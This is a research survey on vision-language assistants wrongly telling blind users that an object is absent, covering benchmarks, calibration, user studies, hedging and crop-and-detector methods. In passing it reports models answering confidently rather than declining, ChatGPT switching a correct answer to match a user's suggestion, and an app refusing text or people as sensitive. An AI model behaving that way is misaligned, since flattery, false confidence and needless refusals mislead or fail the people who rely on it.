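When the question stated the scoring rule, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined more often as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

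This argument explains why a model answers when it could decline, but not why it answers "no". Without a penalty for wrong answers, the best guess is whichever answer is more likely, which may be "yes" for a mouse in an office and "no" for a train there. POPE fits the argument in one respect, because it allows only "yes" or "no" and gives no credit for admitting doubt.

The argument explains missing hedges less well. If a model answers "I don't see any keys, but the left side is blurred", a grader could count this as "no", and the warning would not lower the score. Scoring by accuracy gives a model no reason to add the warning, but it doesn't necessarily discourage it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their division into correct, incorrect and declined answers leaves out phrases such as "I would guess".

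The evidence that scoring rules caused the behavior is also indirect. Nine of the ten popular tests in the preprint grade answers only as right or wrong, but none of the ten tests for object presence. The TRAPSBench results are consistent with the argument, because models declined far more often once they were allowed to. Pramono and colleagues also name rewards for committed answers as a possible cause. Another possible cause is that models follow instructions too literally. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found that newer and larger models handle uncertain inputs better, but that following instructions strictly still often leads them to hallucinate. A question that seems to require a "yes" or "no" could have the same effect.

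### Testimony or measurement?

Most of these studies treat stated confidence as a measurement and check it against accuracy. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that this is a category error. A token probability can be treated as an instrument reading, but "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, like a witness's report. People judge a witness partly by the reasons given and by whether the witness becomes less certain when those reasons weaken. On this view, an assistant that mentions a blurred edge should also be less confident about what lies there.

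The paper proposes three standards for such testimony:

- Confidence should fall when something undermines the evidence.
- It should match the reasons that the model gives.
- What the model states in words should agree with what the image shows.

The researchers tried this approach on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 30 image-classification items, adding noise, covering parts of the image, challenging the answer in words, or applying pressure without giving a reason. The model cited specific visual details to support its answers, but when the image was mildly damaged, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even when the evidence it cited had weakened. Thirty items are enough to illustrate the problem but not to estimate how common it is, and naming an image's subject is a different task from denying that an object is present.

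Calibration is also worth measuring. According to the paper, it can reveal the overconfidence, though not the mismatch between confidence and reasons. An assistant could meet the first two standards and still be wrong more often than its stated confidence implies. It might lower its confidence from 95% to 85% because of a blurred edge, and give the blur as its reason. Only a count of many such answers would reveal that its denials at 85% confidence were right just 60% of the time.

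Stated confidence can be informative even when its numbers are wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 in text models' stated confidence. It then used a separate set of questions to measure how often the models were right at each level of stated confidence, and adjusted the stated numbers to match. This reduced the errors to between 0.005 and 0.032. The corrected values helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after controlling for token probability.

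A correction like this would need separate data for "no" answers and for different kinds of photos to work for false denials, because a single adjustment can fail on dark photos, as Ferdous's did.

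## What a wrong "no" does to someone who cannot check it

If an assistant wrongly says that the keys are on the table, the user reaches for them and learns within seconds that the answer was wrong. But a user who is wrongly told that the keys aren't there goes to look in another room, where nothing she finds will reveal the mistake. None of the studies described below compares the consequences of these two errors, so the comparison that follows is based only on reasoning.

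### Which errors come to light

Suppose she needs one minute to feel all over the table and 20 minutes to search the rest of the home. A false "yes" wastes a minute, but after a false "no" she spends 20 minutes searching elsewhere and then still has to think of going back to the table.

She could also ignore the "no" and feel the table first. Let q be the chance that the keys are there despite the answer, c the time it takes to check by hand and S the time it takes to search elsewhere. Checking first saves time on average if

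q × S > c, or q > c / S.

Here the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. In the earlier example, the chance that the keys were in the picture after a failed search was 9% for a sharp photo and 41% for a blurred edge, so she should feel the table in both cases. A flat "no" discourages this because it suggests that q is close to zero. If she had dropped the keys on a lawn that takes ten minutes to search by hand, the threshold would be 50%, and she would probably do better to take another photo.

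Users tend to discover an error when the answer sends them to the object. The answer that does so isn't always "yes", as the last row of this table shows.

| Question | After a wrong "yes" | After a wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Are my keys on the table? | She feels the table and finds nothing | She searches elsewhere |
| Is there a stain on this shirt? | She changes out of a clean shirt | She goes out in a stained one |
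| Is there mold on this cheese? | She throws away good cheese | She may eat moldy cheese |
| Is my guide dog still next to me? | She carries on, although the dog has gone | She reaches down and finds the dog |

She can't easily check for the stain or the mold by touch, so either error could go unnoticed. But "no" is the answer she would take to mean it is safe to go ahead.

### Two weeks with GPT-4o

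The most detailed record of errors in daily use comes from Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. They built an app that was modeled on Seeing AI and used GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. Twenty blind and low-vision people used the app for two weeks in late 2024. It described each photo in one sentence and then answered questions. The participants produced 551 diary entries, each with a photo, its description, any conversation and, in most cases, a short survey.

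They asked 626 questions, and the researchers judged 549 of them answerable from the photo. The app replied to those 549 as follows.

| Reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6% |
| Partly false | 43 | 8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 11% |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 22 | 4% |

In total, 122 replies (22.2%) contained something false. Counting only the 468 questions that the app tried to answer, the share rises to 26%.

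Most of the refusals concerned text or people, often because the model treated the content as sensitive. The refusals had little to do with poor photos. When text was unreadable, the model gave a confident-sounding answer instead of declining.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did not count false denials separately. The closest category is the 104 questions that asked the app to confirm something, such as whether there was orange juice in the picture. The app answered 68% of these correctly, so at most 33 of its replies were false denials. The true number is probably much lower, because the 33 also include refusals, incomplete answers and false confirmations. Other categories may also contain false denials. One man who had dropped his AirPods outside asked whether the app saw headphones on the floor. The researchers classed this as a question about location and don't report the app's answer.

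The scores for the initial descriptions don't measure missing objects either. A description received full marks if it contained nothing invented, and 92% met that standard. A description of a table that left out the keys would also have received full marks.

In one exchange that looks like a false denial, a participant asked whether there was any blue mold on his cheese, and the app replied that there was no visible blue mold. A friend who was with him then confirmed that there was some. The reply was false if the mold showed in the photo, but the published account doesn't establish whether it did. If the mold was on the underside, the reply was true of the photo but still misleading about the cheese.

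The participants mostly trusted the app. Their average rating was 3.76 out of 5, and only 26 of the 446 completed surveys gave one of the two lowest ratings. These low ratings typically followed an error that the user discovered right away, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. Surveys and questions are different units, so the 26 can't be compared directly with the 122 false replies. Still, the pattern suggests that people lose trust when they discover an error, and that a false denial they never discover leaves their trust intact. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking because the app had been right so often.

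OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o, so the error rates apply to a 2024 assistant. The participants were all experienced users of such apps, and the researchers had advised them not to base critical decisions on the AI alone. Beginners without that advice might check its answers less often.

### What the Be My AI conversations can and cannot show

Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues collected 418 interactions with Be My AI from 11 blind participants, 55 in the lab and 363 during ten days of everyday use. The participants judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Of the everyday conversations, 286 were short and successful, and 53 were fairly short and unsuccessful. The other 24 were long, with a median of 10.5 rounds, and had mixed results.

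Self-reported success is a poor way to find false denials. Someone who asks whether her shirt has a stain, hears "no" and leaves the house would report a success even if the stain were visible. The participants caught some errors when an answer clashed with what they already knew. One heard that her bag of salad had expired in February 2024 and knew it couldn't be that old. But a few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs, which they had no easy way to check.

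The paper contains no exchange that is clearly a false denial. The closest case involves a woman who was looking for her TV remote and wished the app would say it didn't see one. The paper doesn't include the app's description or specify whether the remote was in the photo, so the app may have omitted a visible remote or described a photo that didn't contain one. Another participant spent ten rounds looking for ranch dressing in her refrigerator and found it. She kept going because she believed the app was right, and the same belief could make a user give up after a false "no".

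The researchers released most of these conversations, 408 in all, with photos, as a public dataset called Ask&Prompt. Their annotations include the user's goal, the setting and whether the task succeeded, among other things. To count false denials, someone would have to pick out every reply in which the assistant says an object is absent, show the photo to sighted raters who haven't seen the reply, and ask them whether the object is there. This would also separate false denials from cases where the object was outside the frame.

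The count would be small, however, because only about 35 of the everyday interactions included a question about where something was, although some questions in other categories also concern presence. If raters found 35 denials and judged seven of them false, the rate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 36%. The dataset could provide examples of false denials from real conversations, but not a precise estimate of how common they are.

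### Eighteen questions about an umbrella

With live video, a user can move the camera and ask again immediately. Chang and colleagues had eight blind or visually impaired people try ChatGPT's live video on everyday tasks. In one task, the researchers placed a folded umbrella on a table in front of the participant, who knew only that it was somewhere in the room. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before she found it.

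The paper doesn't give the replies to her earlier questions or say where the camera was pointing each time. It therefore doesn't show whether any of those replies were false denials, so the number 18 reflects her effort and can't be used as the system's error rate.

She also had a good reason to keep asking, because the researchers had told her that the umbrella was in the room. People searching at home don't have that assurance. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that her umbrella is in the room, and each question has a 30% chance of detecting it if it is. After five negative answers, the chance that it is there all the same is

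0.5 × 0.7⁵ / (0.5 × 0.7⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 14%.

Many people would stop at that point. The calculation also assumes that each question is an independent attempt. If all five answers came from the same blurred view, the last four would add little information, and the chance would still be close to 41%.

Silence can have the same effect as a "no". Another participant slowly turned a spice bottle in front of the camera, and ChatGPT said it would tell him when it could see the main label. It stayed silent through a full turn, and he concluded that it couldn't read the label. Others asked it to speak up when it saw the umbrella, an obstacle or a sign. But this version spoke only when spoken to, so users couldn't infer anything from its silence.

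Challenging an answer wasn't a reliable check either. ChatGPT correctly read the scent on two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit. When the participant asked whether it was sure it wasn't peppermint citrus, it switched to peppermint citrus and kept giving that answer. She felt it tended to say yes to whatever she suggested. A user who answers a false "no" with "Are you sure? I left them there" might therefore get a "yes" that is just as unreliable, though it would at least lead her to feel the table.

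### How many errors people notice

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how often blind users notice a wrong answer. Twelve blind and low-vision people identified 15 grocery items at home, twice each, with an app built for the study. The app was an image classifier, an older kind of system that picks a label from a fixed list and can't hold a conversation. After each label, participants judged whether it was right and said how certain they were.

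The app was right 76% of the time. On average, the participants noticed 49% of its errors, and repeating the task didn't significantly improve this. The table shows the average number of trials per person and how often the participants felt certain or very certain of their judgment.

| What happened | Trials per person | Felt certain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, accepted | 21.8 | 90% |
| Wrong label, accepted | 3.7 | 84% |
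| Wrong label, rejected | 3.2 | 76% |
| Correct label, rejected | 0.8 | 40% |

People felt almost as certain when they accepted a wrong label as when they accepted a correct one, so their confidence did little to help them spot errors. Eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify. When they rejected a label, they were right about 80% of the time. Their main problem was that they failed to suspect many of the wrong labels.

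The participants in the study were holding the objects they asked about. They could feel that a carton of broth was full of liquid, so they noticed when the app called it diced tomatoes. They had more trouble with products that feel the same, such as Coke and Diet Coke. After a false denial, the user has no object in her hand whose weight or shape she can check against the answer. People may therefore notice even fewer false denials than wrong labels, but the study didn't test that. Memory can sometimes help, since a user who clearly remembers putting her keys on the table has a reason to doubt the "no".

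### Ways to check a "no"

Many people don't check at all. Before the task, Hong and Kacorri interviewed the participants about each camera app they used regularly, which gave 20 pairs of person and app. In nine of those pairs, the person never verified the app's answers.

Those who do check use several methods. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind people who often used such apps. The interviewees tried the apps in familiar, low-risk situations, relied on touch and other nonvisual skills, brought in sighted people selectively, and compared different apps and devices. Participants in the Be My AI study used similar methods. They were most cautious about answers about location, which they confirmed by walking over and touching the object. Some wanted a sighted person's help with medication.

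These methods differ in how well they would expose a false denial. Touch works if the user still goes to the place the assistant has ruled out. Testing the app beforehand can also help. A user can put her keys on the table, photograph them ten times and count how often the app finds them, which gives her a rough idea of how reliable it is on that table in that light.

Repeating the question is less useful because a model may give the same wrong answer every time it is asked about the same photo. One Be My AI user asked about colors a couple of times and trusted the answer if it stayed the same.

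Asking a second app is more useful than asking the same one again if the two apps make different mistakes. In the blurred photo example, there was still a 41% chance that the keys were there after one "no". If a second app has an independent 30% chance of finding them in the same photo, its "no" lowers that figure to 33%. If both apps miss the keys for the same reason, it stays at 41%. A "no" on a new, sharp photo in which the app would find the keys 90% of the time lowers it from 41% to about 7%. So if the photo is the problem, taking a new one helps far more than asking a second app about the old one.

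### Harm that users know about

Hanuschock and Silverman asked people in the United States who use AI descriptions whether an AI mistake had ever hurt them. Of the 290 blind and low-vision users, 61 (21%) said yes, compared with about 9% of the sighted users. One user got wrong information about a tax form but avoided the consequences by checking with a human. An AI told another user that the instructions on a tube of ointment were to chew four tablets twice a day, which was too absurd to follow.

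Hanuschock and Silverman suggest two reasons for the gap. Blind users can't check the image by eye, and some use AI for more consequential tasks, such as reading medical or financial documents. The survey can't separate these explanations.

The 21% figure also counts only harm that people traced to the AI. Someone who spent an evening looking for keys that were in her first photo may blame her memory instead. The figure could therefore understate the total harm from AI descriptions, and it doesn't show how much of that harm came from false denials. The published examples are all errors in reading text.

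Disabled users, most of whom were blind or had low vision, were somewhat more likely than nondisabled users to rate the descriptions as mostly accurate (59% versus 52%). People who can't see the picture may miss errors that sighted users notice, but the gap could also exist because the two groups used AI for different purposes.

### Does a hedge help?

A hedge could prompt a user to check an answer she would otherwise have accepted, but it could also make her doubt a correct one.

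The experiment closest to this question appears in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017). MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues first observed six blind or visually impaired people, who trusted automatic captions a lot. When a caption didn't fit the rest of a post, the participants made up details to reconcile the two. The researchers then tested different wordings online with 100 blind or visually impaired people. People were more likely to conclude that the caption was wrong when the wording stressed the chance of an error, and more likely to assume that some detail was missing when it stressed the chance of being correct.

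"I'm 60% sure there are no keys" and "There's a 40% chance that I missed your keys" express the same probability. If the result also holds for denials, the second wording should lead more people to check. But those captions clashed with the text around them, which gave readers a reason to be suspicious. A false "no" gives users a similar reason only if they already expect the keys to be there.

Later experiments used text chatbots. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed the improvement to people accepting fewer wrong answers, although people still accepted some. Because overall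 accuracy rose, any loss from doubting correct answers must have been smaller than this gain. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence. With the standard explanations, people overestimated how often the model was right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. With the matched wording, their confidence came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the hedges did more than lower trust in every answer.

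Neither experiment used photographs or focused on blind users, and the participants were not searching for an object. But together the experiments suggest that a hedge works best when it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

Suppose an assistant says "no" 100 times and is wrong 22 times, the same rate as LLaVA-1.5 on the hardest POPE questions. Suppose also that the user checks every hedged answer and accepts the rest.

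| Hedges | Answers she checks | False denials she finds | Wrong answers among the flat "no" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On no answers | 0 | 0 | 22 of 100 (22%) |
| On all answers | 100 | 22 | None |
| On 30 answers, including 18 of the wrong ones | 30 | 18 | 4 of 70 (6%) |
| On 30 answers chosen at random | 30 | about 7 | about 15 of 70 (22%) |

Hedging everything catches every error only if she actually checks 100 times, and she would probably start ignoring a warning that never varies. A developer would want the third row, which requires a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. In Ferdous's tests, token probability did this well in blurred photos but not in very dark ones. With dark photos, the result could look like the last row. This might even be worse than having no hedges, because a user who has learned that doubtful answers come with a warning may place more trust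 in answers without one.

A false "no" gives the user no cue that the photo may be at fault, whereas "Don't know" does. In Hong and Kacorri's study, the app said "Don't know" when its confidence was low, which happened 216 times. The participants, none of whom had expertise in machine learning, then had to take another photo, but they chose what to change. They turned the object to show a different side in more than half of the cases and changed nothing in only ten.

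### The wish for a short answer

Users have asked for assistants to say when they are unsure. One participant in the GPT-4o study wanted the app to say "I can't be too sure" before a probable answer, and another preferred a best guess with a caveat to no answer at all. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also include stating uncertainty openly among the nine behaviors they recommend for visual assistants.

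Other users want shorter answers. In the Be My AI study, participants wanted a plain yes or no about whether a bag contained broccoli, whether there was snow on the grass and whether a park bench was empty. The woman with the spray bottles wanted ChatGPT to answer "just yes or no", as long as it was accurate. Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about confidence ratings. Some thought ratings would save time by letting them quickly discard doubtful results, while others expected the extra information to interrupt what they were doing.

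Part of this conflict is about length. In everyday use, Be My AI produced a median of 160 words per conversation, compared with 10 from the user. "I don't see the remote, but the left side is blurred" has 11 words. The woman looking for her remote could hear it nearly as quickly as the reply she had wished for, and she would also know what to fix in the next picture.

The rest of the conflict is harder to resolve, because even a short warning takes time and attention, and most of the answers that carry one may be right. One man suggested a button for when he is in a hurry, which would shorten the reply about his clothes to "no stain, it's good to go". He would be asking for the shortest answer when he had no time to check it, and he couldn't easily find a stain by touch.

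## Looking again before saying "no"

An assistant that has found no keys can search the photo again before it answers, without asking the user for anything. It can crop the photo to part of the table, enlarge that part and repeat the question. On POPE's adversarial questions, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B denied 17% of the objects that were present, and one such method reduced this to 12%. A second look can recover detail that the model lost or overlooked, but only if the camera captured it.

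### From a first "no" to a second answer

For the keys, a second look has four steps:

1. Choose one or more regions of the photo where the keys might be.
2. Cut these regions out of the original photo and enlarge them.
3. Ask about the keys again for each region.
4. Combine the answers.

The crop has to come from the original photo because the model's copy may have lost the detail. With a crop 672 pixels wide, the keys would be 40 pixels wide in LLaVA-1.5's input, instead of 7 with the full photo.

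If one crop clearly shows the keys, the assistant can say so. If none does, the answer depends on how well the search covered the photo. Suppose the keys have a 20% chance of being in each third of the photo and a 40% chance of being outside it. If the keys are in the region searched, a close look would find them 90% of the time in the two sharp thirds (d = 0.9) but only 30% of the time in the blurred left third (d = 0.3). As in the earlier formula for a failed search, each miss multiplies the chance for the searched region by 1 − d, and all the chances are then rescaled to total 100%.

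| Searched without success | Left third (blurred) | Middle third | Right third | Not in the photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Right | 24% | 24% | 2% | 49% |
| Right and middle | 31% | 3% | 3% | 63% |
| All three | 24% | 3% | 3% | 69% |

Not finding the keys in one crop is a reason to search elsewhere in the photo. Even after all three searches, there is a 31% chance that the keys are in the photo, and if they are, they are probably in the blurred third.

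Models can make this kind of adjustment, at least roughly. Liu and colleagues divided each of 150 aerial photos into nine regions and asked a model where the target was. When they showed it a close-up of an irrelevant region, the probability it gave that region fell to almost zero, and the probability it gave the true location rose.

### Choosing where to look

Attention can guide the crop. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, found that models usually attend to the right part of an image even when they answer incorrectly. Their most successful method with LLaVA-1.5 works as follows:

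1. Ask the question and record how much attention each patch receives as the model starts to answer.
2. Ask for a general description of the image, record the attention again, and divide the first set of values by the second. This removes patches that attract attention whatever the question is.
3. Slide windows of several sizes over the result and choose the one that stands out most from its surroundings.
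4. Enlarge that part of the image and give it to the model along with the whole image.

On V*, a test about small details in large photos, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42.4% to 62.3%. Most of the gain depended on computing attention separately for blocks of the photo. Computing it on the shrunken whole photo instead raised accuracy to only 47.6%, probably because many targets had become too small to attract attention. On POPE, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 87.3%, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of that gain came from fewer denials.

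They also tested ideal crops, based on people's markings of where the answer was. For text covering less than 0.5% of an image, these crops raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 39% to 70% and GPT-4o's from 66% to 76%. The gains were much smaller for large text. In one example, the early model BLIP-2 failed to recognize a small street sign, but the probability of the correct answer rose with tighter crops around the sign.

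If the model never attended to the keys, a crop guided by attention may miss them too. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead examines regions where attention is below 20% of its maximum, enlarging each by factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 and checking whether the object is visible there. It does this only for claims with high uncertainty, so a confident false denial would not trigger the search. *Seeing What Matters* combines relevance to the question with a measure of how distinctive each part of the image is, which might help with keys on a bare table.

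Liu and colleagues' method, FOVEA, has the model propose a crop, then compares it with versions 0.8 and 1.5 times its size. It prompts the model three times per version to judge whether the crop contains enough information to answer the question, and uses the version with the most "yes" replies. The model can then crop again, for up to ten turns.

Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy on V* was 81.2% from the whole photo, 83.8% with its own crops and 85.3% with FOVEA. On a harder set of aerial photos, accuracy was 45.1% with the model's own crops and 47.6% with FOVEA. A slower version that also simulates the model's next move reached 54.7%.

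These tests mostly ask about details of objects that are in the photo. When an object may be absent, no single crop can justify a "no", because the object could be elsewhere in the photo.

### When a detector finds nothing

A second look can also use an object detector, a program that draws boxes around the things named in a request and gives each box a score. *Global Context or Local Detail?* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two detectors, Grounding DINO and OWLv2. Its method, Active-Look, draws boxes in green where the detectors agree and in red where they disagree. The model then receives the original image, the marked image and, if the detectors disagree, an enlarged view of the disputed region.

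Jiang and colleagues report precision and recall on POPE's adversarial split, so both kinds of error can be calculated:

| Model | Present objects denied | Absent objects reported (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28% → 21% | 20% → 17% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 27% → 23% | 10% → 6% |
| InternVL2-8B | 27% → 20% | 12% → 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17% → 12% | 15% → 11% |

All four models denied fewer objects, and three also fabricated fewer, so the method didn't just make them say "yes" more often. The evidence for InternVL2-8B conflicts, because its precision implies that fabrications rose to 15%, while its published accuracy implies that they fell to 10%.

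Enlarging a region without the comparison between detectors helped the older LLaVA-1.5 almost as much, reducing its denials to 22%. Qwen3-VL-8B's denials fell only from 17% to 16%. The newer model already takes in more detail, so it may have less to gain from enlargement alone.

Suppose the detector finds no keys. Active-Look's instructions include the rule "No Detection = Likely No", unless the model can clearly see the object in the original image. The instructions in Liu and colleagues' system forbid the model to conclude that an object is missing "solely based on an empty tool result". The model has to compare the result with what it sees. If it doesn't see the object either, it should try something else, such as cropping a smaller region and running the detector again.

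| Photo | "No detection, likely no" | No conclusion from an empty result alone |
|---|---|---|
| Keys at the edge, recognizable when enlarged | Probably a false denial | Further crops may find them |
| Keys at the edge, with too little detail for the model | A quick false denial | A longer search, then probably a false denial |
| No keys | A quick, correct "no" | A longer search, then probably a correct "no" |

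Active-Look's exception is unlikely to help in the first row, because if both detectors miss the keys, there is no disputed region to enlarge. The system also shrinks the whole image to at most 384 pixels on its longer side, which would leave the keys less than 8 pixels wide. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when both detectors miss an object.

How much an empty result means depends on the detector. *MissingBench-Verified* includes results for a larger version of OWLv2 on 118 photos, before and after an essential part was edited out. At its default setting, it found only 47% of the parts that were present and correctly found nothing in 84% of the edited photos. If half the photos contain the part, it is there in

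0.526 / (0.526 + 0.838) ≈ 39%

of the cases where the detector finds nothing. For another detector, YOLOE, the figure is 49%, so its silence is almost no evidence of absence. Parts such as drain holes may be harder to detect than keys, but "likely no" is a weak basis for a flat denial when a detector misses this much. Making OWLv2 more sensitive raised its detection rate to 80%, but it then reported the missing part in 59% of the edited photos.

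Liu and colleagues' rule is better suited to finding the keys but requires a longer search. No one has compared the two rules on the same photos. Both systems must eventually give an answer, and Active-Look allows only "yes" or "no", even when the search has left a region unresolved.

### Why the second look may miss the keys too

Enlarging a blurred region may help a model use the detail that remains, as it did with the digits in the earlier tests. But if the keys have blurred into a featureless streak, enlarging the region will not restore the lost detail.

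The crop can also miss the object. In a test with 50 questions about aerial photos, Liu and colleagues' system got 25 wrong, and in all 25 cases the right region was never among the crops it considered. If the target is invisible in the shrunken photo, nothing there directs the model to the right region. Starting from nine places instead of one reduced the number of missed regions to seven, but the number of correct answers rose only from 25 to 27. In 13 of the remaining failures, the system had chosen a useful crop. Even with crops chosen by people, accuracy on the full set of 150 questions was only 68%.

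A misplaced crop can be worse than no crop. When Jiang and colleagues deliberately shifted the crop boxes away from the objects in a counting test, InternVL2-8B's accuracy on simple scenes was 48.2%, compared with 53.6% without a second look. The model relied on the misleading close-up even though it also had the full image.

A second look often fails on the same photos as the first, so it helps less than its own success rate suggests. Suppose 100 photos show keys at a blurred edge. The first look finds the keys in 30 of them, and an enlarged crop would find them in 60. If those 60 include all 30 that the first look found, the crop finds the keys in only 30 of the 70 photos where the first look missed them, or about 43% rather than 60%.

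If the two looks fail independently, the crop finds the keys in 60% of the 70 missed cases, or 42 photos, leaving 28 false denials. But the photos missed on the first look are probably harder. If the crop succeeds in all 30 photos where the first look succeeded, only 30 of its 60 successes are among the 70 missed cases, leaving 40 false denials.

The last column below assumes that the keys are in half of all photos and that neither look invents them.

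| Second look | Missed keys it recovers | False denials left | Chance the keys are there after two failed looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged crop, independent errors | 42 of 70 | 28 | 22% |
| Enlarged crop, same hard photos | 30 of 70 | 40 | 29% |
| Same photo again, same result every time | 0 of 70 | 70 | 41% |

A developer should therefore measure how often the second look succeeds after the first has failed, not how often it succeeds overall.

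### Extra chances to say "yes"

A system that accepts a "yes" from any crop also has more chances to mistake a crumpled receipt for keys. If each of nine crops has an independent 5% chance of a false "yes", the chance of at least one false "yes" is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) measured this effect in a search through stored pictures of apartments in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*. Each apartment had 100 to 1,000 pictures, and 30% of the requests were for objects that weren't there. The table compares three ways of searching. An object that was there counts as found only if the system returned a correct picture of it.

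| Search method | Present objects found | Absent objects correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Detector on every picture | 72.5% | 67.6% |
| Detector on the five likeliest pictures | 63.8% | 92.5% |
| Same five, with a language model weighing captions and detector scores | 78.3% | 77.5% |

Running the detector on every picture found more objects than running it on five, but it also falsely reported finding almost a third of the absent objects. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per picture would produce this result over 100 pictures. The third method found more objects than the exhaustive search and made fewer false reports, so selecting and weighing the evidence can help more than checking more pictures.

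Whether extra false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photos contain keys at a blurred edge. At the rates in the middle row of the earlier table, a second look finds the keys in 30 of those photos after the first look missed them. If it also reports keys in 5% of the 900 photos without any, it adds 45 false alarms. These outnumber the 30 recovered sets, but each takes the user a minute to check by feeling the table, while each recovered set can save her a 20-minute search. In total, the second look saves her up to 600 minutes of searching and adds 45 minutes of checking.

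### Whether the model uses what it sees

A good crop doesn't help if the model interprets it to fit what it already expects. In *MissingBench-Verified*, one model cropped a picture of an aircraft whose horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, had been removed. The crop clearly showed where the stabilizer should have been, but the model concluded that the crop had cut it off.

The researchers also gave ten models a simulated detector result reporting that the removed part was not detected. When the models received it before their first answer, they correctly answered "not visible" 58% to 73% of the time, compared with 44% to 75% without it. When they received it after their first answer and were asked again, the range was 48% to 82%. Many models still called removed parts visible despite correct evidence against them.

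These errors are fabrications, in which the model reports an object that isn't there. The same resistance to an empty detector result could help a user whose keys the detector has missed. The test doesn't show whether a model that has said a visible object is absent would change its answer if a detector drew a box around it.

The unedited photos, for which "not visible" was always wrong, do provide a small, direct test of false denials. Three models answered both with and without tools for cropping the image and adjusting its contrast:

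| Model | False denials without tools, out of 118 | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |

The counts, calculated from the published percentages, are too small to establish whether the tools helped, but they show that access to cropping doesn't guarantee fewer denials.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, address a related problem, in which models crop irrelevant regions and then answer without using them. After each crop, a second copy of the model receives only the question and the crop, and judges whether the crop helps. The first copy receives the verdict and the reason for it. The system keeps helpful crops and discards the others. Training also rewards the model for the share of its tool calls that work and prove helpful:

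reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls.

On V*, the method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.4%. Of the correct answers that used crops on the hardest set of large photos, 53% used at least one relevant crop, compared with 5% for a version trained without the verdicts or this reward.

The definition of "helpful" causes a problem for questions about absence, because the judge marks a crop as unhelpful if it doesn't contain the object in question. A sharp view of an empty part of the table is the evidence a justified "no" requires, yet the system would discard the image and keep only the written verdict. The reward also encourages precise crops but discourages thorough searches. A model that found the keys at once would earn a reward of 1, while one that checked three empty regions before finding them in the fourth would earn 0.25.

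The judge is also the same model, so it may miss the same blurred keys and discard the crop that shows them. This task would be better suited to a separate judgment of whether the crop shows the requested region clearly, regardless of whether the keys are in it.

### The cost in time

Zhang and colleagues' attention-guided method added 1.2 seconds per question for LLaVA-1.5 on a workstation graphics processor and 14 seconds on an ordinary processor. Active-Look took about 2.3 times as long as a single look. In Paul and colleagues' robot search, checking 1,000 pictures took about five minutes, while selecting a few first took less than two seconds.

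Liu and colleagues report that, on the aerial photos, FOVEA processed 6.5 times as many input tokens as a model using its own crops without refinement, and the slower version processed 9.5 times as many. Wang and colleagues' system used fewer tokens than three comparable cropping models because it discarded unhelpful images and made fewer tool calls.

A few extra seconds may be acceptable for a still photo of a kitchen table. But with live video, the user may have moved the camera before the answer arrives, so the answer could describe a view no longer in front of her.

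An app can limit the delay by searching again only after a first "no", since a "yes" can't be a false denial. Some of the methods save time differently, and can skip a closer look that might have corrected a false denial. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* re-examines only uncertain claims, so it would not check again if the model were confident but wrong that the keys weren't there. Active-Look enlarges a region only when its detectors disagree, so it would not look closer if both missed the keys.

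## When to decline to answer, and how to ask for a better picture

If a second look also finds no keys, the assistant can say "no" or ask for another photo. The better choice depends on how likely the keys are to be there anyway and how much a wrong answer could harm the user. She may accept a 9% chance that the assistant missed her keys, but probably not a 9% chance that it missed a pill she needs to take.

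### When a flat "no" is worth the risk

Let p be the probability that the object is there although the assistant hasn't found it. Let M be the cost to the user of a wrong "no", and A the cost of taking another photo. A flat "no" does harm only if the object is there, so its expected cost is p × M. Asking for a photo costs A either way. "No" is therefore the better reply only if

pM < A, or p < A / M.

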